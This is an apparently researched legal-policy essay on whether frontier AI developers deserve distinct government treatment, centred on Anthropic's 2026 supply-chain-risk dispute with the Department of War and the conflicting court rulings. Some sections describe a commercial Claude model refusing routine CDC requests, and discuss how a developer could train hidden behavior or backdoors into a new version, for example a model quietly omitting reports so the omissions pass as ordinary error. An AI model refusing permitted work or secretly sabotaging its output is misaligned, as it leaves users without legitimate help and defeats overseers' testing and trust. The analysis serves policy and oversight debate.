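# Whether frontier AI developers warrant distinct government treatment under national security and constitutional law

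## What is a frontier AI developer, and what would distinct treatment mean?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American examples. The US government buys from these companies and also wants some control over them, and in 2026 these two aims conflicted. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" (an official finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems) after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two federal courts, ruling under different statutes, reached opposite results. The dispute raises the wider question of whether frontier AI developers differ from other suppliers in a way that the law should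 recognize and, if so, whether they therefore lose any of the protection that the Constitution gives to companies generally.

Legislators need a criterion that is easier to measure than capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, uses computing power. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is an imperfect proxy for capability, because a wasteful training run can exceed the threshold without producing a leading model, and an efficient one can produce a leading model while staying below it. Under both the statute and the everyday definition, a frontier developer has to train models, so a defense contractor that builds Claude into its own software does not qualify, however heavily the military relies on the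 result.

Training begins with a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Deployment means putting a copy of the weights on computers where people can use the model. Sometimes these are the developer's own servers, which customers reach over the internet. For sensitive government work, they may belong to a cloud provider or another contractor. A deployed copy does not change by itself. To change it, the developer has to produce new weights, and somebody has to install them in place of the old ones. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a trial court ruling by Judge Rita Lin, treats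 this as undisputed for Claude on military systems, where the Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into use.

The argument for special treatment rests mostly on two features of this arrangement. First, the developer has privileged access, meaning that it can train, alter, replace or withdraw its model in ways a customer cannot. Second, the model is a black box. A customer can test its outputs, but nobody, including the developer, can fully explain its internal workings. A customer therefore has to ask the developer to change how the model behaves, and may get no good explanation of why it behaved as it did.

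### Three claims in one

The case for distinct treatment is that frontier developers share features that other suppliers lack, that those features justify separate rules, and that companies under those rules may have less constitutional protection. Any one of these claims can be false even if the other two are true, but it is easy to establish the first and assume the rest.

A feature of frontier AI developers supports distinct treatment only if they actually have it and it sets them apart from other companies. If Anthropic could reach into a military network and switch Claude off during an operation, that would be a strong reason for special rules, and perhaps for imposing them with little formal process. A Department memorandum of March 2, 2026 warned of roughly this risk, but Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. That argument therefore failed on the facts, whether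 or not its reasoning was sound. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which ruled for the government, relied on a different feature, which Anthropic admits. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and these have more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin also pointed out that many defense software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. If that possibility exists across the industry, it doesn't distinguish AI companies.

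Or the features may be real and distinctive, but separate rules may still be unnecessary because existing tools are adequate. Anthropic takes this position in its own case. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the argument by Anthropic's lawyer that the government can simply choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. In the California case, the Department answered that ordinary purchasing powers do not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor, when its model is part of something another company sells.

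There may also be good grounds for separate rules that leave developers' constitutional rights intact. SB 53 looks like an example. The law requires frontier developers to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, duties that a maker of accounting software does not have. A developer can still challenge the law, or a penalty under it, with every constitutional argument available to any other business.

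A feature that all frontier developers share cannot explain a measure against only one of them, though it can support a rule for them all. This mattered in California, where the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and so had to argue that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

### Four kinds of state action

"Distinct treatment" covers government actions that have little in common legally. The government may choose a supplier, regulate an industry, exclude a company from dealings with others, or compel a company to act, and the Constitution limits each differently.

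A government has the most freedom when it chooses what to buy, much as any customer does. Even in ruling for Anthropic, Lin took it as undisputed that the Department may choose its AI vendor. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a government contractor when officials end a contract because of something the contractor said. Courts then balance the speech against the government's interests as a buyer, using the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a schoolteacher's letter to a newspaper.

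Regulation binds companies whether or not they sell to the state. An agency needs a statute to regulate, and a company is entitled to ask what the rule is. The government's criteria are not always public, however. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a June 2026 White House executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview certain new models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. The paper contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under powers set out in a published law.

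Exclusion goes beyond the government's own purchases and affects what other companies may do. In its narrow form, a federal procurement statute lets an agency bar its contractors from using a particular supplier for the agency's work. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a much broader exclusion on February 27, 2026, under which no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this. According to Lawfare's notes from the hearing, they also accepted that such a broad boycott is closer to regulation than to contracting. When the government regulates, it loses the more lenient standard that applies to it as a buyer.

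Compulsion can mean an order to supply a product or to withhold it. Three days before announcing the exclusion, Hegseth warned Anthropic that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to give priority to national defense orders. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models. According to RUSI, the company suspended access for every customer in order to comply. A government that commandeers a product may owe compensation and must show that Congress gave it the power, whereas a customer who stops buying owes the seller nothing for the lost sale.

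### The safeguards

The First Amendment protects the speech of companies as well as individuals. It forbids retaliation, meaning government punishment for protected speech, and it often bars the government from making people say things they do not want to say.

The Fifth Amendment is the source of three safeguards. The federal government may not take life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. It must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts also read the amendment to guarantee equal protection, which the Fourteenth Amendment expressly requires of the states. Equal protection means that a government needs a reason to treat similar people or companies differently.

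The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, including those of business premises and papers. For an AI developer, the obvious case would be an official demand to inspect model weights or training records.

A bill of attainder is a law by which a legislature punishes a named person or an identifiable group without a trial. The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing such laws. Because the ban concerns legislation, it fits an act of Congress against one AI company much better than an order from a cabinet secretary. The separation of powers is the more natural objection to the order, since the president and his officials need authority from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills on that ground in 1952, during the Korean War.

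For some of these safeguards, mainly equal protection and free speech, judges evaluate the government's justification for a rule at one of three levels of scrutiny. Under rational-basis review, a rule survives if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and the challenger has to show that no plausible aim would support it. Courts review most economic regulation this way, and the government nearly always wins. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a substantial connection between the aim and the rule. Courts apply it to distinctions between men and women and, in a similar form, to rules that burden speech regardless of its content. Strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that it has a compelling aim and that its means are narrowly drawn, usually the least restrictive available. Courts apply it to racial classifications and to most rules that single out speech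 because of its content.

The level of judicial scrutiny depends mostly on what a rule does to a company rather than on what the company makes. If a statute required every frontier developer to guard its model weights against theft, an equal protection challenge would get only rational-basis review, because courts do not give AI companies special protection as a group. A statute that forbade the same developers to criticize military uses of AI would face strict scrutiny, even though the companies would have the same privileged access and the same opaque systems in both cases.

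Other safeguards have their own tests. A retaliation claim depends largely on whether the speech caused the punishment. For due process, courts follow *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh the company's interest at stake, the risk of error in the procedure officials used, the value of additional procedure, and the government's interest in not providing it.

### Removed, outweighed or met

A company can lose a constitutional case in quite different ways, and they have different consequences for everyone else in its industry.

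The safeguard sometimes does not apply, because foreign actors often have no due process rights to assert. Judge Lin thought this was probably why 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense procurement law at issue in her court, omits the hearing a contractor would ordinarily get before exclusion.

In other cases the safeguard applies, but the government has a strong enough reason to override it. Under the *Pickering* test, for example, the government's interest in running its operations can outweigh a contractor's interest in protected speech. The government has to justify each override with evidence.

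The government may instead satisfy the safeguard with less procedure than usual. Courts allow it to freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets and give notice afterward, because a warning would give the group time to move the money. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 makes a similar exception for government suppliers. Under one of its provisions, Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may exclude a supplier at once, but must give notice and an opportunity to respond as soon as practicable. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion gave Anthropic due process. Under Section 3252, Lin found no urgency and held that the government had to give notice and a chance to respond before acting.

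A frontier AI developer would have fewer rights than other companies only if a safeguard stopped applying to it because it develops frontier AI. When the government satisfies a safeguard, or other interests outweigh it, the developer loses but has the same rights as anyone else. The D.C. Circuit's treatment of free speech is a clear example. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that exclusion was a serious enough harm to support a claim. Anthropic lost because the judges thought its refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had caused the exclusion. Another developer with better evidence of motive could win under the same rule.

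Deference, the weight a court gives to the government's own judgment, complicates this because a safeguard can apply in every case yet help no one if courts defer enough. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes the D.C. Circuit's call for "more deference" on "assessments of national security." Lin agreed that the government is owed deference on such questions, but quoted the Supreme Court's 2010 statement that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role," then asked what evidence the Department had that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

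## What did the US government do to Anthropic in 2026, and what have the courts decided?

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute began. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Department's AI office signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, with the company. A month later the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, arranged to offer Claude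 Gov to all three branches.

Throughout this period, Anthropic's contracts included usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses of its models. Its terms for military work were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike itself.

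### From negotiation to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

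On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Department's negotiating position general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to include an "any lawful use" term in all contracts for AI services. This term lets the Department use a model for any legal purpose. On paper, the policy applied equally to every AI company. The dispute with Anthropic then became public. Newspapers reported both sides' positions from unnamed sources, and Amodei published an essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies," a subject he also discussed with the *New York Times* on February 12.

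Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He did not suggest the models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide Claude on those terms.

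### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War, which depended on it more heavily, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. The post cited no statute.

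This order affected the whole executive branch, including agencies that have nothing to do with weapons or intelligence. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs shut off access over the following days. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

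### The ban on contractors

Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after the president's post. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced the ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and the company, effective immediately. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud provider with one Pentagon contract from renting servers to Anthropic for Anthropic's ordinary consumer business. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months and called the decision final.

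Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it had not yet heard directly from the Department or the White House about the state of the negotiations. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's measures. One partner switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they all stood.

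### The formal designations

Hegseth's formal action came later and was much narrower than his post. On March 3 he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, and the company received the notices on March 4. The Section 3252 designation barred Anthropic from supplying the Department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Section 4713 allows a similar exclusion but defines supply chain risk more broadly. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that the written determination behind the Section 4713 notice did not arrive until March 19.

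Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of Department contracts, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Within the Department itself, the chief information officer ordered components on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

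Negotiations continued after the designations. On the morning of March 4, a day later, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with what Michael had written about the company two days before.

### The Michael memorandum

Hegseth made the Section 3252 designation on the recommendation of two senior officials, who attached a four-page memorandum by Michael dated March 2. Lin found that this memorandum was the government's entire rationale for all the measures before her, though Michael completed it three days after the president and Hegseth announced their measures. The D.C. Circuit also drew on it for the Department's reasons under Section 4713.

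Michael's technical grounds were Anthropic's access to Claude and the model's opacity. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, a claim that Lin rejected on the facts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the appellate opinion, reports that he also cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also warned that Claude might "drift," or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. Because the model is a black box, he argued, the Department might be running a system with hidden biases or backdoors controlled by what he called "a hostile party."

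Those concerns could apply to any frontier developer, and Michael described the original problem as "potentially manageable." He argued that Anthropic's conduct during the negotiations had made it an unacceptable threat. The company had insisted on contract terms stricter than the law and, he wrote, had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." In a later court declaration, he traced this to a December 4 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Having to phone a supplier during an operation would still burden a military commander, even if the supplier intended it as a concession.

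Michael also cited the company's conduct in the press, accusing Anthropic of using the talks for public relations and of behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner" in the media during private negotiations. In court, the government added an internal memo that Amodei reportedly sent to staff on February 27, hours after the break, when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. In it, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater." But the leaked text appeared on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designations, and the March 3 documents do not mention it.

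Finally, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the existing terms clearly permitted that use. In his view, this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit press reports that identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to those reports, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software contractor, about the role its technology played.

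Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Department before February 27 that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation, and the government did not dispute this. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. It is unclear from the documents whether the executive was asking about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless gave the episode weight. It described the episode as a dispute over what the contract allowed, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. This reading is stronger for the government because it does not require Anthropic to have planned any sabotage. A customer can reasonably worry about a supplier that raises such questions during an operation, even if the supplier later withdraws them.

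### Why there are two cases

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9 because Congress set up different routes for reviewing the two designations. A company that an agency excludes under Section 4713 must petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days, and no other court may review the exclusion. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, the president's order, and Hegseth's ban on contractors in a federal trial court, the Northern District of California.

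The split also meant that Lin was reviewing all three measures, including the two social media posts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under Section 4713. Either court could therefore rule on its own designation without deciding whether the other one was valid.

### The rulings so far

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26 that temporarily blocked all the measures before her while the case continued. The Department could still stop using Claude and hire another supplier by lawful means. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), she suspended the order for a week to give the government time to appeal, and the Justice Department filed its notice on April 2. The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the appellate court for California and other western states, but the government did not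 ask for an emergency stay of the injunction.

On April 8, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court considered the case, but agreed to hear it quickly. The judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict." For the time being, the Department could keep excluding Claude under Section 4713, while an injunction blocked it from using the other statute.

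Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reports that in April Lin declined to pause the California case while the appellate courts considered the dispute. On August 27 she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without trial when the important facts are undisputed. Anthropic won on free speech, on due process and under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for court review of agency decisions. The government won on the separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken only interim steps or done nothing.

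The panel in Washington heard argument on May 19. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The fifteen included one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from 149 former judges. On June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, and later that month the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first. On September 25 the court denied both petitions 2-1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

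The two judgments conflict more on the constitutional claims than on the statutes. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. On the constitutional claims, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The Department may still exclude Claude under Section 4713, but the California ruling went against the president's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

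Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had given the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, and full-court rehearings are rare.

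The status of the case in the Ninth Circuit is less clear. Both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the pause was still in effect on August 27. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September removed the reason for the pause, but by then Lin had issued her final judgment, which normally replaces a temporary injunction and leaves little for such an appeal to decide. The government ordinarily has 60 days to appeal a civil judgment, so the deadline would have fallen in late October. It is unclear from public reporting whether the government appealed.

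## Does a developer's access to its models set it apart from other suppliers?

The government's technical case against Anthropic began with privileged access, which supports a better argument than the one Michael's memorandum made. A truck manufacturer's opinions about a war don't affect how the Army's trucks drive, but a company that trains a model influences which requests the model carries out or refuses. When the military needs a more capable model, it has to go back to a developer, whose leaders may by then have new views about how wars should be fought. If they hold those views strongly, they could train them into the next version without telling anyone.

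Anthropic's descriptions of its own work give this argument some support. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains the model to follow a written "constitution." According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, this training makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles," including respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality." An officer who relies on Claude to sort intelligence reports on targets for an air strike might reasonably ask how those values will affect its work.

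The argument applies even if the company acts in good faith. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, criticized Judge Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. In her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), Lin summarized the Department's position as being that the Department, not a private company, must decide which functions of its AI tools are safe.

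How much a developer's access supports this argument depends on when the developer could use it. A developer might affect a military customer while training a model, when delivering a new version, through the servers that run the model, or during an operation.

### Training

Training gives a developer the most influence, and neither side disputes this. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic adds safeguards that monitor use in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene or change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

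The two restrictions at the center of the dispute are contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on military work or directly see how the Department uses the model. The government worried that Anthropic might train its model to enforce terms like these. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon argued the company could encode restrictions on lawful uses that the Department would be unable to monitor.

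The government's best example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian agency responsible for national public health. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which was built for the public and refused some of the agency's prompts. It may have done so because questions about dangerous pathogens, which are routine at the CDC, can look suspicious from an anonymous member of the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government on a fix, and in the emails between Amodei and Michael that winter, the company called the problem "almost resolved."

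Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit majority counted such refusals against the company whatever the reason for them, and the Pentagon said that Claude had also refused some Pentagon tasks, according to Courthouse News. The CDC incident shows that a supplier's design choices can unintentionally block legitimate public work, and that the customer may then need the supplier's help to fix the problem. But the agency was also using the wrong version for the job, which buyers of ordinary software do too.

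### Delivery of a new version

Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way Microsoft patches Windows, so even a small change requires a new model, which the Department and outside cloud companies then test. The testers give it prompts that imitate real work, including the Department's intended uses, and compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. It responds to the Department's feedback and requests, and the Department decides when to install the new model.

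Anthropic can change a model already in use only by replacing it completely, so every change has to pass through a checkpoint that the customer controls. But a replacement is harder to test than a patch. Someone testing a patch can concentrate on the part of the program it alters, whereas a new model may behave differently anywhere. The Department therefore has to test the whole model again, and its tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of.

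### Hosting

Whoever operates the computers running a model can stop it, but Anthropic does not operate the ones on the Department's systems. Its role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Department or a prime contractor. It cannot see military users' prompts.

Anthropic has far more control over its commercial service. In June 2026, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer at once, although it did so because of a government order and not because it objected to anything they were doing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

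Michael's warning did not fit the Department's actual arrangement, though it would have been reasonable if military units had used Claude through Anthropic's own servers. A legal rule based on access would therefore have to depend on who hosts the model, which can vary between contracts with the same developer.

### Live operation

Once a copy of Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company told the D.C. Circuit the same thing. The copy's weights are fixed, so it cannot "drift," as Michael warned it could. It can still become less useful as the world changes, because it lacks information about weapons that appeared after its training unless somebody supplies it. Becoming outdated in this way is no more reason to suspect the developer of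 a model than the maker of a printed map.

The model might still refuse a task during an operation, without anyone at Anthropic intervening, if training has given it a tendency to refuse certain requests. Such a refusal is a problem for a commander even if its cause dates from months earlier. This danger is more realistic than remote shutdown, but the Department can look for it before deployment. The Department also has the same problem with any other developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as OpenAI and Google do.

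### From a kill switch to an altered version

The government never explained how Anthropic could technically carry out the mid-operation shutdown that Michael feared most, and by summary judgment the government's lawyers no longer claimed that Anthropic could. They relied instead on a secondary point in his memorandum, that a new model might contain an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that introduced vulnerabilities the Department would find hard to detect.

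Hidden behavior trained into a new version is a more plausible risk. Anthropic trains every new version, and research since 2025 has found that auditors can sometimes, but not reliably, uncover behavior deliberately hidden in a trained model. An altered model could overlook a few relevant reports in each batch without refusing any request, and its users might mistake the omissions for ordinary error.

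Lin rejected the argument for lack of evidence. The Department had tested Claude extensively and offered nothing to show that its tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. Its lawyers cited the company's description of the testing in support of their own case. The Department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Because it controlled when future models would go into use, Lin saw no emergency that could excuse acting without notice. This reasoning is a good answer to the claim of urgency but a weaker one to the long-term risk, because a military that keeps turning down new versions will fall behind.

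The D.C. Circuit majority made much the same point. Anthropic had told the judges that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The majority also read "manipulate" in Section 4713 to cover restrictions that a company builds in openly and for good motives.

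The amber argument is correct about the technology. Frontier models improve so quickly that a two-year-old model is a poor substitute for a current one, which is not true of most office software. The Department will therefore keep needing new models, but not necessarily from Anthropic. It can run the version it has already tested while it finds another supplier, and Hegseth's order allowed up to six months for such a transition. Afterward, it will depend in the same way on whichever company trains the replacement.

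The government's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of altered versions. In April 2026, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. If Anthropic wanted to get an altered model into government systems, a new model would give it the opportunity. The agencies may have had a safe way to use Mythos, perhaps on isolated computers, but the government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

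### Three kinds of supplier

Lin argues that other defense software vendors pose the same risk through their updates. Comparing a conventional vendor with the two ways of supplying a frontier model helps test that claim.

| | Conventional software with vendor updates | Hosted AI service | Model installed on the customer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the product changes | The vendor sends an update, which some products install automatically | The developer can replace the model on its own servers | The developer trains a new model, and the customer tests and installs it |
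| What the supplier can see | It varies; many products send usage data back | Prompts pass through the developer's servers | Nothing, under the Department's arrangement |
| Whether the supplier can stop it | Sometimes, through an update or a license check | Yes, at once | No, once the copy is in place |

Other suppliers have sent out harmful updates, though Lin gave no examples. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program sold by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, installed the updates, and the code went unnoticed for months. SolarWinds was a victim, but a disloyal vendor could have done the same thing more easily. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update installed itself,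 so customers had no chance to test it first. Antivirus software needs such deep access to a computer that Congress banned the products of one Russian maker, Kaspersky, from federal systems in 2017. Anthropic has nothing like this access to Claude on military systems.

Earlier suppliers have also had their own views about war. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service for controlling drones. A satellite operator can do this during a battle because the signal passes through its network. Michael feared that Anthropic would do something similar, but Anthropic has no means of doing so.

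Lin's comparison is less convincing once a customer suspects sabotage. After investigators discovered the attack on Orion, they could find the malicious code, read it and remove it. Nobody can reliably do the same with a harmful tendency spread across a model's billions of parameters. Malicious code also often does things a legitimate program wouldn't, such as contacting an unknown server, whereas bad advice from a sabotaged model can look like the mistakes all models make. At the May argument, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg. These concerns are serious, but they come from the model's opacity, not from the developer's access to it, and would remain even if the developer went out of business after delivery.

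Depending on a supplier for changes is also an old problem in military procurement. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a guide that the Department published in August 2025 to help its contracting officers obtain intellectual property rights in military AI systems, so that it could modify and upgrade them with or without the original contractor. Legal rights alone would be less useful with a frontier model, because the Department would also need the weights, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to train such a model. The Department therefore depends more on the developer than it does on most software suppliers, but this is still the kind of dependence that the guide tries to reduce by negotiation.

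### What access can justify

On this evidence, privileged access makes frontier developers different from other suppliers in degree. They have more influence before delivery than most suppliers, because training shapes how a model responds across an enormous range of tasks, but once the model is on a customer's own systems they may have less than an antivirus company or a satellite operator. Their influence before delivery could support rules for all frontier developers that sell to the military. For example, the government might require them to disclose the refusals they have trained into a model, or to guarantee the Department the right to keep a tested version running. The Department could also ask for both in its next contract.

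A developer's access to its models is a poor reason to act against it alone, because OpenAI and Google train their own models too. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Those vendors would have the same power over their models during training, so Anthropic stood out for what it might do with that power. That difference is a sensible reason for a buyer to prefer a rival's product. A company that accepts an "any lawful use" term has at least promised to allow such uses, and the Department may have a claim for breach if the company secretly trains its model to refuse them.

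To exclude Anthropic as a likely saboteur, the government needs more than the company's access to its models. It needs some reason to think Anthropic would secretly do what it had openly refused to agree to. A company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Access could still have given the government a technical reason that applied only to Anthropic if the company had insisted on running Claude from its own servers during military operations while its rivals handed over copies, or if the Department's audit had found a hidden change.

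## Does limited transparency justify separate treatment?

The complaint that AI is not transparent can refer to either of two problems: models are opaque even to the companies that train them, and companies may withhold information they have, such as test results, incident reports and details of how they use their models internally. A legislature can order companies to disclose this information, but a disclosure order cannot solve the first problem because the companies have no explanation to disclose.

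### How much of a model anyone can explain

The phrase "black box" is slightly misleading, because Anthropic can look at every number inside Claude. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the developer can record all of them. It is harder to work out what they mean, which is the aim of interpretability research.

For years, the main goal of interpretability research was to split a model into parts with identifiable functions and fully explain how they combine to produce its behavior. This has proved difficult. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and coauthors described a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

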